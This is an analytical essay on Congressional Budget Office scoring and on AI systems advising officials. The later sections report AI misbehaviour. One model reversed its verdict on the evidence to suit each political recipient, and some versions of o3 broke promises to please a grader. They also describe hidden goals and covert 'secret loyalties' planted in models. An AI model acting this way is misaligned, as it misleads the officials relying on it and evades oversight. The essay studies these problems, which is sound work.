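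Tariffs explain much of the revenue error. CBO projected $76 billion in customs duties, but the government collected $195 billion because the administration raised tariffs after the projection. CBO doesn't try to predict such changes, by long-standing agreement with the budget committees. Without customs duties, the deficit error falls to 0.3% of GDP.

CBO's errors are far larger in some years. For 2023, it underestimated spending by 9% and overestimated revenue by 11%, so it underestimated the deficit by 3.9% of GDP. Its revenue projection for 2009, published just as a recession was beginning, was 25% too high.

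A better test is to compare CBO's errors with those of other forecasters. The table combines figures from two CBO sources. *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (CBO 2023) compares the agency's forecasts with the administration's and with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. The other source is CBO's evaluation of its revenue projections since 1982. A positive average error means the forecasts were too high. The typical error is the root mean square error, which gives more weight to large misses.

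| Forecast | CBO, average error | Administration, average error | Blue Chip, average error | CBO, typical error | Administration, typical error | Blue Chip, typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real growth over two years (points a year) | About 0 | 0.3 | About 0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Real growth over five years (points a year) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Ten-year interest rate over five years (points) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
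| Revenue, next fiscal year (%) | 1.2 | 1.7 | – | 7.0 | 7.4 | – |
| Revenue, sixth year (%) | 5.6 | 7.4 | – | 11.6 | 13.2 | – |

CBO's forecasts are about as accurate as those of private forecasters and slightly more accurate than the administration's. Overestimating growth by half a percentage point a year implies an economy about 2.5% larger than the actual one after five years. The administration's interest-rate forecasts were closer to actual rates on average. That may also reflect optimism, since low rates make deficits look smaller, and rates kept falling further than forecasters expected.

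These errors can be split into informational and distributional losses by treating the average error as the bias. In the sixth-year revenue projections, the average error accounts for about 23% of CBO's mean squared error and 31% of the administration's, so most of the error in both is ordinary uncertainty. But about three-fifths of the gap between the two mean squared errors comes from the administration's greater average optimism, which a neutral forecaster should be able to remove.

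The advantage is smaller for near-term deficits, where CBO (2024) found that its errors were similar to the administration's. Krause and Douglas (2006), in *Does agency competition improve the quality of policy analysis?*, find that the quality of OMB's projections has often deteriorated since Congress created CBO, and that the two agencies share information and produce work of similar quality.

That seriously challenges the view that competition makes forecasts more accurate. It also means Congress shouldn't treat agreement between the two offices as independent confirmation. But a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effect of a new rival from changes in the economy. A forecast that is no more accurate than the president's can still be more useful to a legislator who doesn't trust the president.

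### Testing for a partisan lean

CBO's revenue record can't rule out a moderate partisan lean. Its average error of 1.2% over about 37 yearly projections could easily be due to chance. If half of these projections were made under Democratic presidents and half under Republican ones, the average errors for the two parties would have to differ by more than 6% of revenue for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

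Comparing CBO with private forecasters in the same year is a more sensitive test because everyone misses the same recessions. But private forecasters aren't a perfectly neutral benchmark. The economist Aeimit Lakdawala reports that when a Republican was president, Republican forecasters predicted higher growth than Democratic ones and made larger errors. Under Democratic presidents, the two groups made virtually identical predictions. If a Republican White House complains that CBO is gloomier than private forecasters, some of the difference may come from Republican forecasters' optimism.

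Academic economists mostly don't see partisan bias at CBO. In Chicago Booth Review's *What Economists Think about the Congressional Budget Office*, Christopher Udry of Yale wrote that there was no credible evidence of it. Anil Kashyap of Chicago stressed that CBO has to assume current law even when this is bound to create errors. These opinions are some evidence of neutrality, but they aren't based on a comparison of scores for Republican and Democratic bills, which is what critics care about most.

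### Writing a bill to suit its score

Legislators know CBO's conventions and write bills to score well under them. The simplest method is a sunset, a date on which a provision expires. A tax cut that would reduce revenue by $100 billion a year has a ten-year score of $1 trillion if it is permanent, but $500 billion if it expires after five years. Its supporters may expect a later Congress to extend it.

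Sponsors can similarly use timing to improve a bill's score. If a program starts in the fifth year, a ten-year score covers only six years of spending. Sponsors can also move later tax payments into the scoring period. CBO can estimate all of this accurately and still give a misleading impression of the policy, because budget rules determine what the score measures and legislators design bills with those rules in mind.

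A subtler problem arises when drafters ask for estimates of several versions of a bill and keep the one with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose five versions have the same true cost, and CBO's estimates have independent, unbiased errors with a standard deviation of $100 billion. The lowest estimate will then be about $116 billion too low on average. In practice the errors would be highly correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but there is still reason to expect laws that went through many drafts to cost more than estimated.

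### The 2025 law and its two baselines

The 2017 tax law cut individual income taxes only through 2025. Republicans had limited the law's ten-year cost to $1.5 trillion, and having these cuts expire helped them stay within the limit. In 2025 Republicans wanted to make most of the cuts permanent in a reconciliation bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act.

Extending the 2017 tax cuts adds to the deficit under a current-law baseline, which assumes taxes would have risen in 2026, but not under a current-policy baseline, which assumes the cuts would have continued. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) explains that laws from 1974 and 1985 determine how CBO builds its baseline. But the budget resolution for 2025 let the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee adjust the baseline for tax policy, so CBO (2025) produced a second score, using JCT's estimates for extending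 26 provisions of the 2017 law.

President Trump signed the bill on July 4. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025) gave the final score on the ordinary baseline. According to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025), that score showed revenue falling by $4.5 trillion and spending by $1.1 trillion through 2034. House Budget Committee Democrats (2025) list both of CBO's figures for the Finance Committee's part of the law, which contains the tax cuts.

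| Effect on deficits, 2025 to 2034 | Current-law baseline | Current-policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Committee's part | +$3,568 billion | −$194 billion |
| Whole law | About +$3.4 trillion | About −$0.4 trillion |

The last figure follows from the others, since changing the baseline lowers the Finance Committee's total by $3,762 billion. Depending on the baseline, the same law therefore either adds trillions to deficits or reduces them slightly, even though expected tax payments are the same in both cases.

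The choice of baseline mattered because the Byrd rule let a senator object to tax cuts that would increase deficits after 2034. Permanent tax cuts would have done so on the current-law baseline, but they had no cost in any year on the other baseline. The Senate's Republican majority upheld the chairman's authority to use the latter.

Supporters of the current-policy baseline reasonably argue that CBO's statutory baseline is inconsistent, because it assumes that many large spending programs will continue after their authorization expires but that most temporary tax cuts will end. The National Taxpayers Union argued in 2019 that a current-policy baseline would also make budget projections much more accurate, which is probably true if the projections are meant to forecast what Congress will do.

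Because the Senate scored the 2025 law against current policy, however, nearly $3.8 trillion in tax cuts never counted against a limit. The score of the 2017 law left out their cost after 2025 because they were due to expire, and the Senate's 2025 score left it out because they were already in place. A consistent current-policy rule would have scored the cuts as permanent in 2017. The 2025 law also contains new deductions for tips and overtime that expire after 2028, so a future Senate could use the same method again.

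CBO's neutrality did not prevent any of this. The office published both scores and explained the difference, so anyone who wanted the information had it, but the majority decided which score would have legal force.

### The critics' case

OpenTheBooks is a group that campaigns for transparency in government spending. Its report *Scoring the Score Keepers* (2026) accepts that CBO's routine forecasts are generally reliable but argues that CBO has badly misjudged landmark laws. In 2010 CBO put the net cost of the Affordable Care Act's insurance provisions at $788 billion over a decade, and two years later the figure was $1.76 trillion.

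This comparison is weaker than it looks. The main provisions took effect in 2014, so the first estimate covered six years of full operation and the second covered nine, as OpenTheBooks acknowledges. The second figure is also a gross cost, while CBO's net estimate in 2012 was about $1.25 trillion.

CBO's errors about who would get insurance, and how, are harder to explain away. For most of the following decade, enrollment on the law's insurance exchanges was only about half of what CBO had projected. Exchange subsidies came to $694 billion through 2024, compared with a 2014 projection of nearly $1 trillion. The expansion of Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, cost $873 billion instead of the projected $802 billion, partly because of unforeseeable pandemic rules. Because the two errors partly cancel, the projections were more useful to legislators for judging the total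 cost than for judging whether the exchanges would work.

OpenTheBooks also lists the 2009 stimulus, for which the estimate rose from $787 billion to about $840 billion. That 7% error seems rather good for an emergency law. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is a better example. According to OpenTheBooks, CBO expected the law to reduce deficits by $238 billion over ten years, but by 2024 the revised figures implied that it would increase them by $300 billion. Many of the law's energy tax credits had no overall cap, so their cost depended on how many people and companies claimed them.

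Other critics object to the precision of scores. *Hubris in Scorekeeping* argues that policymakers rely too heavily on single numbers, whoever produces them. CBO publishes ranges for its economic forecasts. In 2023 it estimated a two-thirds chance that growth would average between 0.6% and 3.1% over the next five years. But budget rules can't easily use a range, so a bill may pass or fail a test by far less than the likely error in its score.

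CBO's conventions can favor some policies over others. The American Prospect objects that CBO assumes federal investments earn half the return of private ones, which makes public investment look less worthwhile. Supporters of tax cuts object that conventional scores leave out effects on the size of the economy. The $3.4 trillion estimate left out these effects, and American Action Forum's *A Closer Look at CBO's Score of the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) notes that it also left out interest. The complaints from left and right could both be correct, since they concern different assumptions, so getting criticism from both sides doesn't prove that CBO is neutral.

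Outsiders can't check all of CBO's work. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to CBO, and a published description of a model doesn't let others run it. CBO has said it will release more of its code and assumptions. This seems the most useful reply it can give critics, because it would let them show exactly which assumption produces a result they dislike.

### Attacks on the office in 2025 and 2026

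While Congress was debating the 2025 bill, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called CBO partisan and said that none of its staff had donated to a Republican since 2000. An activist quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation called CBO a "captive institution". Donations might show what some employees want, but not whether their estimates favor it. CBO's director, Swagel, had worked for a Republican administration.

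The dispute continued after the law passed. Hussein (2025) reported in *CBO slashes economic growth forecast for 2025 as Trump tariffs heat up* that CBO cut its growth forecast in September and the White House dismissed it. According to American Action Forum's *How CBO’s Latest Economic Projections Compare to Other Forecasts*, the new forecast for 2025 is 1.4%, below the latest projections from both OMB and the Federal Reserve.

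CBO asked Congress for $75.8 million for 2026, 8.2% more than the year before, to expand its staff from 270 to 285. Congress sets this budget, so it could weaken the office without dismissing anyone.

The president has no part in choosing CBO's director, but he nominates the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress and can sue it for withholding money. Rosenberg's *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of OMB, to a 15-year term. GAO had found that the administration repeatedly broke the law on withholding funds, and OMB had disputed its findings. Democrats called the nomination an attempt to avoid oversight.

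The risk to CBO's neutrality comes from Congress. The director's current term ends on January 3, 2027, the day a new Congress convenes and Republicans give up control. If the two officials who appoint the director then belong to the same party, neither will have a partisan reason to reject the other's choice.

### Britain's budget office

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which began work in 2010, has more direct power over the executive than CBO does. The OBR produces the government's official forecasts, so the chancellor, Britain's finance minister, doesn't have a rival set like OMB's. The chancellor nominates the OBR's chair, and a committee of the House of Commons can veto the choice. Unlike CBO, the OBR examines only the government's policies, so it can't tell Parliament what an opposition proposal would cost.

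In September 2022 the British government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Its borrowing costs jumped, and it abandoned most of the cuts within weeks. Other things also alarmed investors, so the episode doesn't show how much the missing forecast mattered. A 2024 law requires an OBR assessment before the government announces any very large package of tax or spending changes. The OBR damaged its own standing in November 2025, when it accidentally put its forecast online before the chancellor's budget speech. Its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned.

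British governments have also exploited a forecaster's conventions. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has to take the government's stated plans as given. For more than a decade, chancellors announced that fuel duty would rise with inflation in later years, which made the fiscal forecast look better, and then froze or cut the duty when each rise was due.

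## Measured behaviour of AI systems that advise officials

Evidence on AI advisers, meaning AI systems whose analysis or recommendation an official uses in making a decision, comes mostly from inventories, leaks and experiments, because an official who consults a chatbot usually leaves no public record of the question or the answer. The Congressional Budget Office, by contrast, signs its estimates and later publishes how large its forecast errors were.

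### What governments use AI for

US agencies must list their uses of AI every year. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 3,611, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Some of the increase probably reflects better reporting, and FedScoop cites NASA, whose listed uses rose from about 18 to 425. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that only half of the listed uses, 1,818, had reached at least the pilot stage.

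The inventory is a poor guide to how often officials take advice from AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report ordinary commercial software in bulk, so an analyst's use of an off-the-shelf chatbot to compare policy options may not appear as a separate entry. Agencies must describe their testing and monitoring of "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is the principal basis for a decision. Advice to an official who has the final say can fall outside that definition, however heavily the official relies on it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that even for high-impact uses already in operation, agencies had left out some required risk information in more than 85% of cases.

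The clearest examples in rulemaking involve public comments. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment.

Agencies also use AI to look for rules to repeal. A post on the law blog Notice & Comment discusses how the housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have used a tool called SweetREX. According to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), government documents show that its makers set it up to find rules that impose costs on businesses, limit innovation or use racial classifications. Officials chose this bias. A list of costly rules doesn't show which ones have benefits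 that justify the cost.

The Transportation Department's use of AI to draft whole rules was still mostly a plan when ProPublica reported on it in January 2026. The department's general counsel wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and told colleagues, "We want good enough." At a demonstration in December 2025, Google's Gemini produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation. ProPublica found only one completed use, a draft aviation rule that the department had not yet published, and learned of it from one staff member.

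By September, the law professor Bridget Dooling considered it established that agencies were using AI to write regulations. But agencies don't disclose which regulations, she explains in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Someone who wants to challenge a rule because AI made the policy choice can't tell which rules to examine. Agency records may not help either, because new guidance sets no single approach to which AI material agencies should keep, as Graham (2026) reports in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*.

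European governments disclose little more about individual decisions. In April 2026 the campaign and research group AlgorithmWatch published *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, an inquiry covering Germany, Switzerland and the UK. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had told a newspaper that he often spends an hour or two a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained seven simple prompts from the technology secretary, but the government rejected broader requests as vexatious.

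Redbox, the British government's in-house tool for research and summaries, had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025. By October the government was closing it down, partly because commercial assistants had become freely available to many departments. Swiss officials have a similar tool, GovGPT, built on a Meta model.

AlgorithmWatch also reports a suspicion that officials got the formula for the US tariffs of April 2025 from a chatbot. Observers worked out the formula and found that several chatbots gave the same one when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove the suspicion.

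### Predicting the reasons for a law

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) reports a test of six language models on 15 proposed Romanian laws. Each proposal had an official memorandum explaining the reasons for it. The researchers gave each model a description of the legal change and told it to write the most likely memorandum. They ran every model five times on every law, and another AI system scored the 450 results against the real memoranda on a scale from 1 to 5.

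| Model | Developer | Overall closeness | Arguments covered | Agreement on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | OpenAI | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

These scores are an AI judge's ratings, not accuracy rates. The judge never gave less than 3, so a score of 4 is the middle of the range it used. It tended to score longer answers higher, and the OpenAI and Anthropic models wrote about twice as much as Meta's, so some of the gap between the families may reflect length. The significance tests treat five attempts at the same law as separate evidence, although there were only 15 laws.

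Claude Haiku usually identified the right kinds of argument but sometimes supported them with invented article numbers or wrong dates. A busy legislator could easily miss such mistakes in a memorandum that otherwise seems competent. All the models did best on routine measures, such as those that put EU directives into Romanian law, where scores averaged 4.53. They did worst on proposals with a particular local history, such as one that set aside money for a religious institution, where scores averaged 3.93.

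Lucau and Voicu conclude that ignorance of context is a greater danger to legislators than a steady ideological lean. In terms of the committee models, they expect informational loss to matter more than distributional loss. But they measured only how closely the AI models matched the memoranda, so they can't compare the two losses.

The task also tests a narrow part of an adviser's job. An official memorandum makes the case for a bill, so a model that reproduces it perfectly gives the legislator the supporters' arguments, which are useful, but not a prediction of what the law would do. A better model would not fix this problem. The scores are also already dated, because none of the six models is among the strongest available in late 2026.

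### Answers that depend on who is asking

Researchers usually measure political lean by giving models questionnaires designed for people. Lucau and Voicu review this work. Rozado gave 24 models eleven such tests and found that most gave left-of-center answers. Yang and colleagues found that 76% of 43 models leaned toward the Democrats in the 2024 presidential race. Yuksel and colleagues found that a model's apparent politics changed with the language of the question.

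An official who knew that an AI system had a consistent bias could correct for it fairly easily, as the floor does with a committee whose bias it knows. Answers that shift toward whatever the user seems to want, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy, are harder to correct for.

AlgorithmWatch ran tests using prompts of the kind officials might write. In one, a policy analyst has to answer two emails about regulating AI, one from the office of a center-left German politician who supports strong rules and one from the office of a center-right politician who worries about the burden on companies. Both offices ask what the evidence most strongly supports. The model wrote to the first office that the evidence favored strong regulation and to the second that it favored caution, stating medium confidence each time.

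AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also express different opinions, and the prompt asks for replies that are as helpful as possible to each recipient. The model's verdict on the evidence changed with the slant of the request, but the example doesn't show that changing the politician's name alone would have the same effect. In other tests, the verdict stayed the same, or the reply included a note that the request was steering the model toward a conclusion. AlgorithmWatch didn't try to measure how often each result occurs.

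A second test changed only the source of an argument. A model rated the strength of a case for nuclear power at 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to a university economics institute, and at 0.58 when the prompt named the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's stated reason was that the foundation was unlikely to have made this argument. That is a reason to check the quotation, but it doesn't make the argument weaker. If the quotation is genuine, the source should make the argument more credible, just as a request for a small subsidy is more credible from a committee that favors large ones.

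The Romanian experiment can't show whether such effects are common, because every model received the same prompt. Repeated runs on the same law typically differed by 0.2 to 0.4 points, which measures chance variation but not sensitivity to wording.

Careful prompting may help. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer, reports that a recent Claude model told to be candid generally refused to argue for plainly wrong legal positions. Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) recommends that officials ask for objections before conclusions, and that anyone reviewing an AI answer also see the prompt. The second recommendation seems especially valuable, because a minister who reads only the reply to the center-right office would not know that the other office got the opposite answer.

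Ascher also suggests asking the same question several times and having more confidence when the answers agree. This catches answers that vary by chance but not an error the model makes every time, just as adding members to a panel doesn't correct for a misleading trial they have all read.

### Do people trust an algorithm more than a person?

Human experts can lose credibility whether they change their advice or stick to it. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) studies this problem in an online experiment with 262 students at Waseda University in Japan.

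In one experiment, a computer chose a blue or a red pot, and a student guessed its color. Three of the five balls in each pot matched the pot's color. In each round, an adviser saw three random draws and recommended a color. The pot stayed the same for 10 or 20 rounds, so a good adviser became better informed over time. An unbiased adviser earned money when the guess was right, and a biased one earned money whenever the student guessed a particular color. The student knew only the chance that the adviser was unbiased, which was 50%, 80% or 100%.

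A student who sees no draws should always follow the recommendation, because the student has no other information. When human advisers might be biased, students followed it only about 75% of the time. They were less likely to follow it just after the adviser had switched colors or when the adviser had repeated a color for many rounds.

Other students got their recommendations from a bot and knew exactly how it worked. An unbiased bot recommended whichever color was more likely given all its draws so far, and a biased bot always recommended its own color. By design, both kinds made a mistake 10% of the time.

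Students followed advice from bots 6.1 percentage points more often than advice from people, but the standard error was 3.5, so the overall difference could be due to chance. The increase was clearest with biased advisers, at 15.2 points (standard error 6.7), compared with 3.0 points with unbiased advisers.

Students' trust in biased advisers did no harm on average in this game. The color a biased adviser recommended was unrelated to the pot, so students would have been right half the time whether or not they followed it. An official who follows a biased adviser on a farm subsidy can do harm on average, because every recommendation pushes the subsidy in the same direction.

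Trust in the unbiased bots was well founded. Nearly 90% of recommendations from unbiased human advisers matched the latest three draws. An adviser who always follows those three draws is right 65% of the time. By the tenth round, a bot that uses all 30 draws is right about 79% of the time, even with its deliberate mistakes.

Data from Kamijo and colleagues cast doubt on their suggestion that people trust bots because they don't suspect them of hidden motives. After the game, students rated bots as less likely to be unbiased than human advisers who had switched colors equally often, by 5.6 points on average. When bias was possible, students also penalized bots for switching colors almost as much as they penalized people (0.75 versus 0.85 on the statistical model's scale). The penalty for each repeated recommendation differed much more, at 0.07 for bots and 0.25 for people.

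A simpler explanation is that students had read the bot's rules but had to guess how a human adviser would behave. The experiment didn't include a human adviser bound by published rules, so it can't separate the effect of the machine from the effect of disclosure. The bot games also lasted 20 rounds, compared with 10 for the games with possibly biased people. The appendix gives identical estimates for the 50% and 80% bot treatments, which looks like a copying error, so some caution about the detailed results is sensible.

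The findings support publishing a formula more than they support using a chatbot, because nobody can give an official a comparably short and complete account of how a language model reaches its recommendations.

### Whether officials defer to AI

Unlike students guessing the color of a pot, officials usually have professional knowledge to weigh against the advice. Psychologists describe two ways they might still misuse it: deferring to a machine without enough scrutiny (automation bias), or following it only when it confirms what they already believe (selective adherence).

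Three experiments in the Netherlands tested for automation bias and for a tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance. The first experiment found no sign of automation bias, even though the algorithm's prediction contradicted other evidence. In the second, 904 participants followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's group, but whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern.

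The civil servants' result is encouraging, but it came shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits, so officials may have been unusually wary. The advice was also a prediction that participants could compare with other evidence. Wildberger, by contrast, describes giving a chatbot loose thoughts, asking it to organize them and add two or three ideas, and repeating this four or five times. He has no single recommendation to accept or reject, and the chatbot may influence which options he considers. The OECD lists automation bias and selective adherence among civil servants as subjects needing more research.

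### Rules on neutrality and accuracy

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, allows US agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and act as nonpartisan tools. It says developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

That exception matters a lot for advice. In AlgorithmWatch's example, the emails supplied the political slant, so a developer could argue that the user had asked for it. In SweetREX, the government itself supplied the criteria. The ban on building in partisan judgments also covers only what developers do intentionally, but a model can pick up a slant from its training data without anyone planning it.

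The order sets no test score that a model must reach. Developers can show compliance by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions and their own evaluation results. OMB's December 2025 guidance tells agencies to obtain such documents and to give users a way to report biased answers. But users who see only their own answers can't easily notice that a colleague with different politics would get a different one. Notice & Comment adds that the government's rules for buying commercial products favor speed and often don't involve a thorough audit.

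European guidance relies more on the official than on the model. The British government's AI handbook requires meaningful human control and tells officials to check AI output. German federal guidelines call for human oversight and traceable results, but let each authority decide which steps to hand to AI. Switzerland's AI competence network goes further, saying that officials must always be able to justify decisions based on generative AI. AlgorithmWatch objects that such rules rarely explain how to check for anything beyond factual errors. An official could verify every fact in both replies about AI regulation and still not notice that the conclusions varied with the recipients' politics.

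Ascher proposes that agencies not use AI for a task if checking the answer's accuracy would take as much work as doing the task themselves. A government lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one court decision more easily than whether it is consistent with every relevant precedent. Summaries of thousands of public comments are a borderline case. Ascher suggests that an agency could run its tool on the comments from an earlier rulemaking and compare the results with what its own staff found.

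These safeguards all depend on people with the time and knowledge to use them. ProPublica reports that the Transportation Department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. An employee who attended the December demonstration came away thinking that the remaining staff's job would be to proofread.

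## Which assumptions of the models fail for AI advisers

The assumptions that matter most for AI advisers are that committees and agencies have stable aims, gain from influencing policy, and know things that took effort to learn. An AI adviser may meet none of these assumptions, so a design that gets good information from a committee could fail with an AI adviser.

| Assumption | Designs that depend on it |
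|---|---|
| The floor knows the expert's bias | Discounting advice, choosing an amendment rule, setting a cap |
| Influence over policy rewards the expert | Closed rules, discretion in return for expertise |
| Experts have different information or aims | Panels, heterogeneous committees |
| Explaining a decision takes effort | Hard-look review as a signal |
| The floor can enforce limits | Delegation with a discretion limit |

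It's also less clear who the expert is. *New development* (2026), an article on governments' use of AI agents, distinguishes three relationships in which aims can diverge: between an official and the AI system, between a senior official and a junior one who uses AI, and between the government and the firm that builds the system. The advice a minister gets on farm subsidies could therefore be slanted by the model, the analyst who wrote the prompt or the developer. Sandri and Novelli, in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, treat AI systems and their providers together as agents whose work democratic institutions can't fully monitor or contest.

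### Does the floor know the bias?

A floor that misjudges an adviser's bias can do worse than it would with no adviser. Suppose it thinks the bias is 0.1, so it responds to "below 0.3" with 0.15 and to "above 0.3" with 0.65. If the bias is really 0.4, the adviser prefers 0.65 in practically every state and always says "above 0.3". The floor's average loss is then 0.106, compared with 0.083 if it ignored the adviser. Delegating with a cap of 0.9, the best cap for a bias of 0.1, would give an average loss of 0.102.

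Not knowing the direction of the bias matters less. If a bias of 0.1 could point either way, the floor can permit any subsidy from 0.1 to 0.9. Its loss is the same 0.0087 as under the best cap, because each limit restrains only an adviser biased toward it.

An AI model's aims can shift while its developer is still training it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In this kind of training, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and high-scoring behavior becomes more common. The researchers trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then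 faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise.

A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. An early version's rates were 40% and 24%. The late version's behavior depended far more than the early version's on what it had learned about the grader, so good advice from one version of a model isn't enough to infer the bias of the next. But these were mostly coding tasks, and we can't infer from them how a finished product would behave when advising on farm policy.

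Developers try to train the aims they want into models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape its Claude models' character often change their behavior only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* similarly reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI, instead of badly behaved AI, made no substantial difference in realistic chat and agent tests.

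*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more reason for optimism. In the study, AI agents developed training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced these failures, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents hadn't used and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The findings are compatible if training works best against failures that people can already measure. There's no standard test for a tendency to favor large farm subsidies, so a government would have to build one.

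A general warning about bias is a poor substitute for knowing how large the bias is. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive with people who had just read that it was biased against their party. They discounted its advice, as the floor discounts a biased committee's advice in the models, even though ChatGPT was correcting their misconception.

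### Aims that someone has hidden

The floor can guess what a member from a farm district wants, but it has no such clue about an AI model whose aims someone has deliberately concealed. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes three forms this could take: a general ideological slant, a hidden trigger that sets off a covert action, and a loyalty that makes the model favor a particular person or organization whenever it can. It cites an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors found the goal if they had the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), but a team that could only ask the model questions did not.

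The foundation argues that US agencies have good reason to check AI models for secret loyalty to a company or a foreign government, but not for loyalty to the executive branch itself. The executive also has power over developers through contracts, export licenses for chips and antitrust enforcement, so a firm might do what the executive wants without being asked. This is an argument from incentives, and the foundation gives no example of a government model with a secret loyalty.

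It proposes that Congress set up its own evaluator, possibly inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) would be a better template, because the president nominates GAO's head but has no say in choosing CBO's director.

### Can influence over policy reward an AI adviser?

Under a closed rule, a committee does research because it can use what it learns to move policy toward its own ideal. Gailmard and Patty's zealots become experts for the same reason. A language model can be made knowledgeable about farming without being given influence over farm policy, because its developer decides what to train it on and a government can buy more computing time for a hard question. A legislature that promised not to amend a bill drafted by AI would therefore give up control without getting more research in return.

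The developer does have interests, and may want influence over AI regulation, where the government has most reason to distrust its advice. It probably has little stake in farm subsidies, which makes it more like a neutral budget office, but it still gains when people use its product. Cheng (2026) found that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and that sycophantic answers made users more willing to use the model again. A firm paid by usage therefore has some reason to make its model agree with users. But the study was about personal advice, and a ministry buying software for thousands of staff may care more about accuracy.

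The government could instead pay for accuracy. Suppose a firm's fee falls by *s* times the squared error of its forecast, and the firm gains *g* for each unit by which it raises the forecast. If it knows the true value *t*, it does best to report

*t* + *g*/(2*s*).

With *g* at 10 and *s* at 50, the forecast is 0.1 too high. Doubling the penalty halves the bias. But the penalty works only if somebody later observes the right answer. That will happen for a forecast of the harvest but not for a forecast of what a defeated bill would have done, which is also why CBO's cost estimates are hard to check. Rewarding a score also encourages the developer to train the model for the score, and the o3 results show how a model can learn to satisfy a grader instead of doing what its developer wanted.

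### Advisers with the same errors

Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so asking several of them the same question helps less than consulting a panel of independent advisers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority of 15 independent advisers would be right 95% of the time even if each was right only 70% of the time.

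Using accurate models from several companies may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same company, but also if they were more accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions, and there were six that all four got wrong. That sample is too small for a reliable estimate of how often such failures occur.

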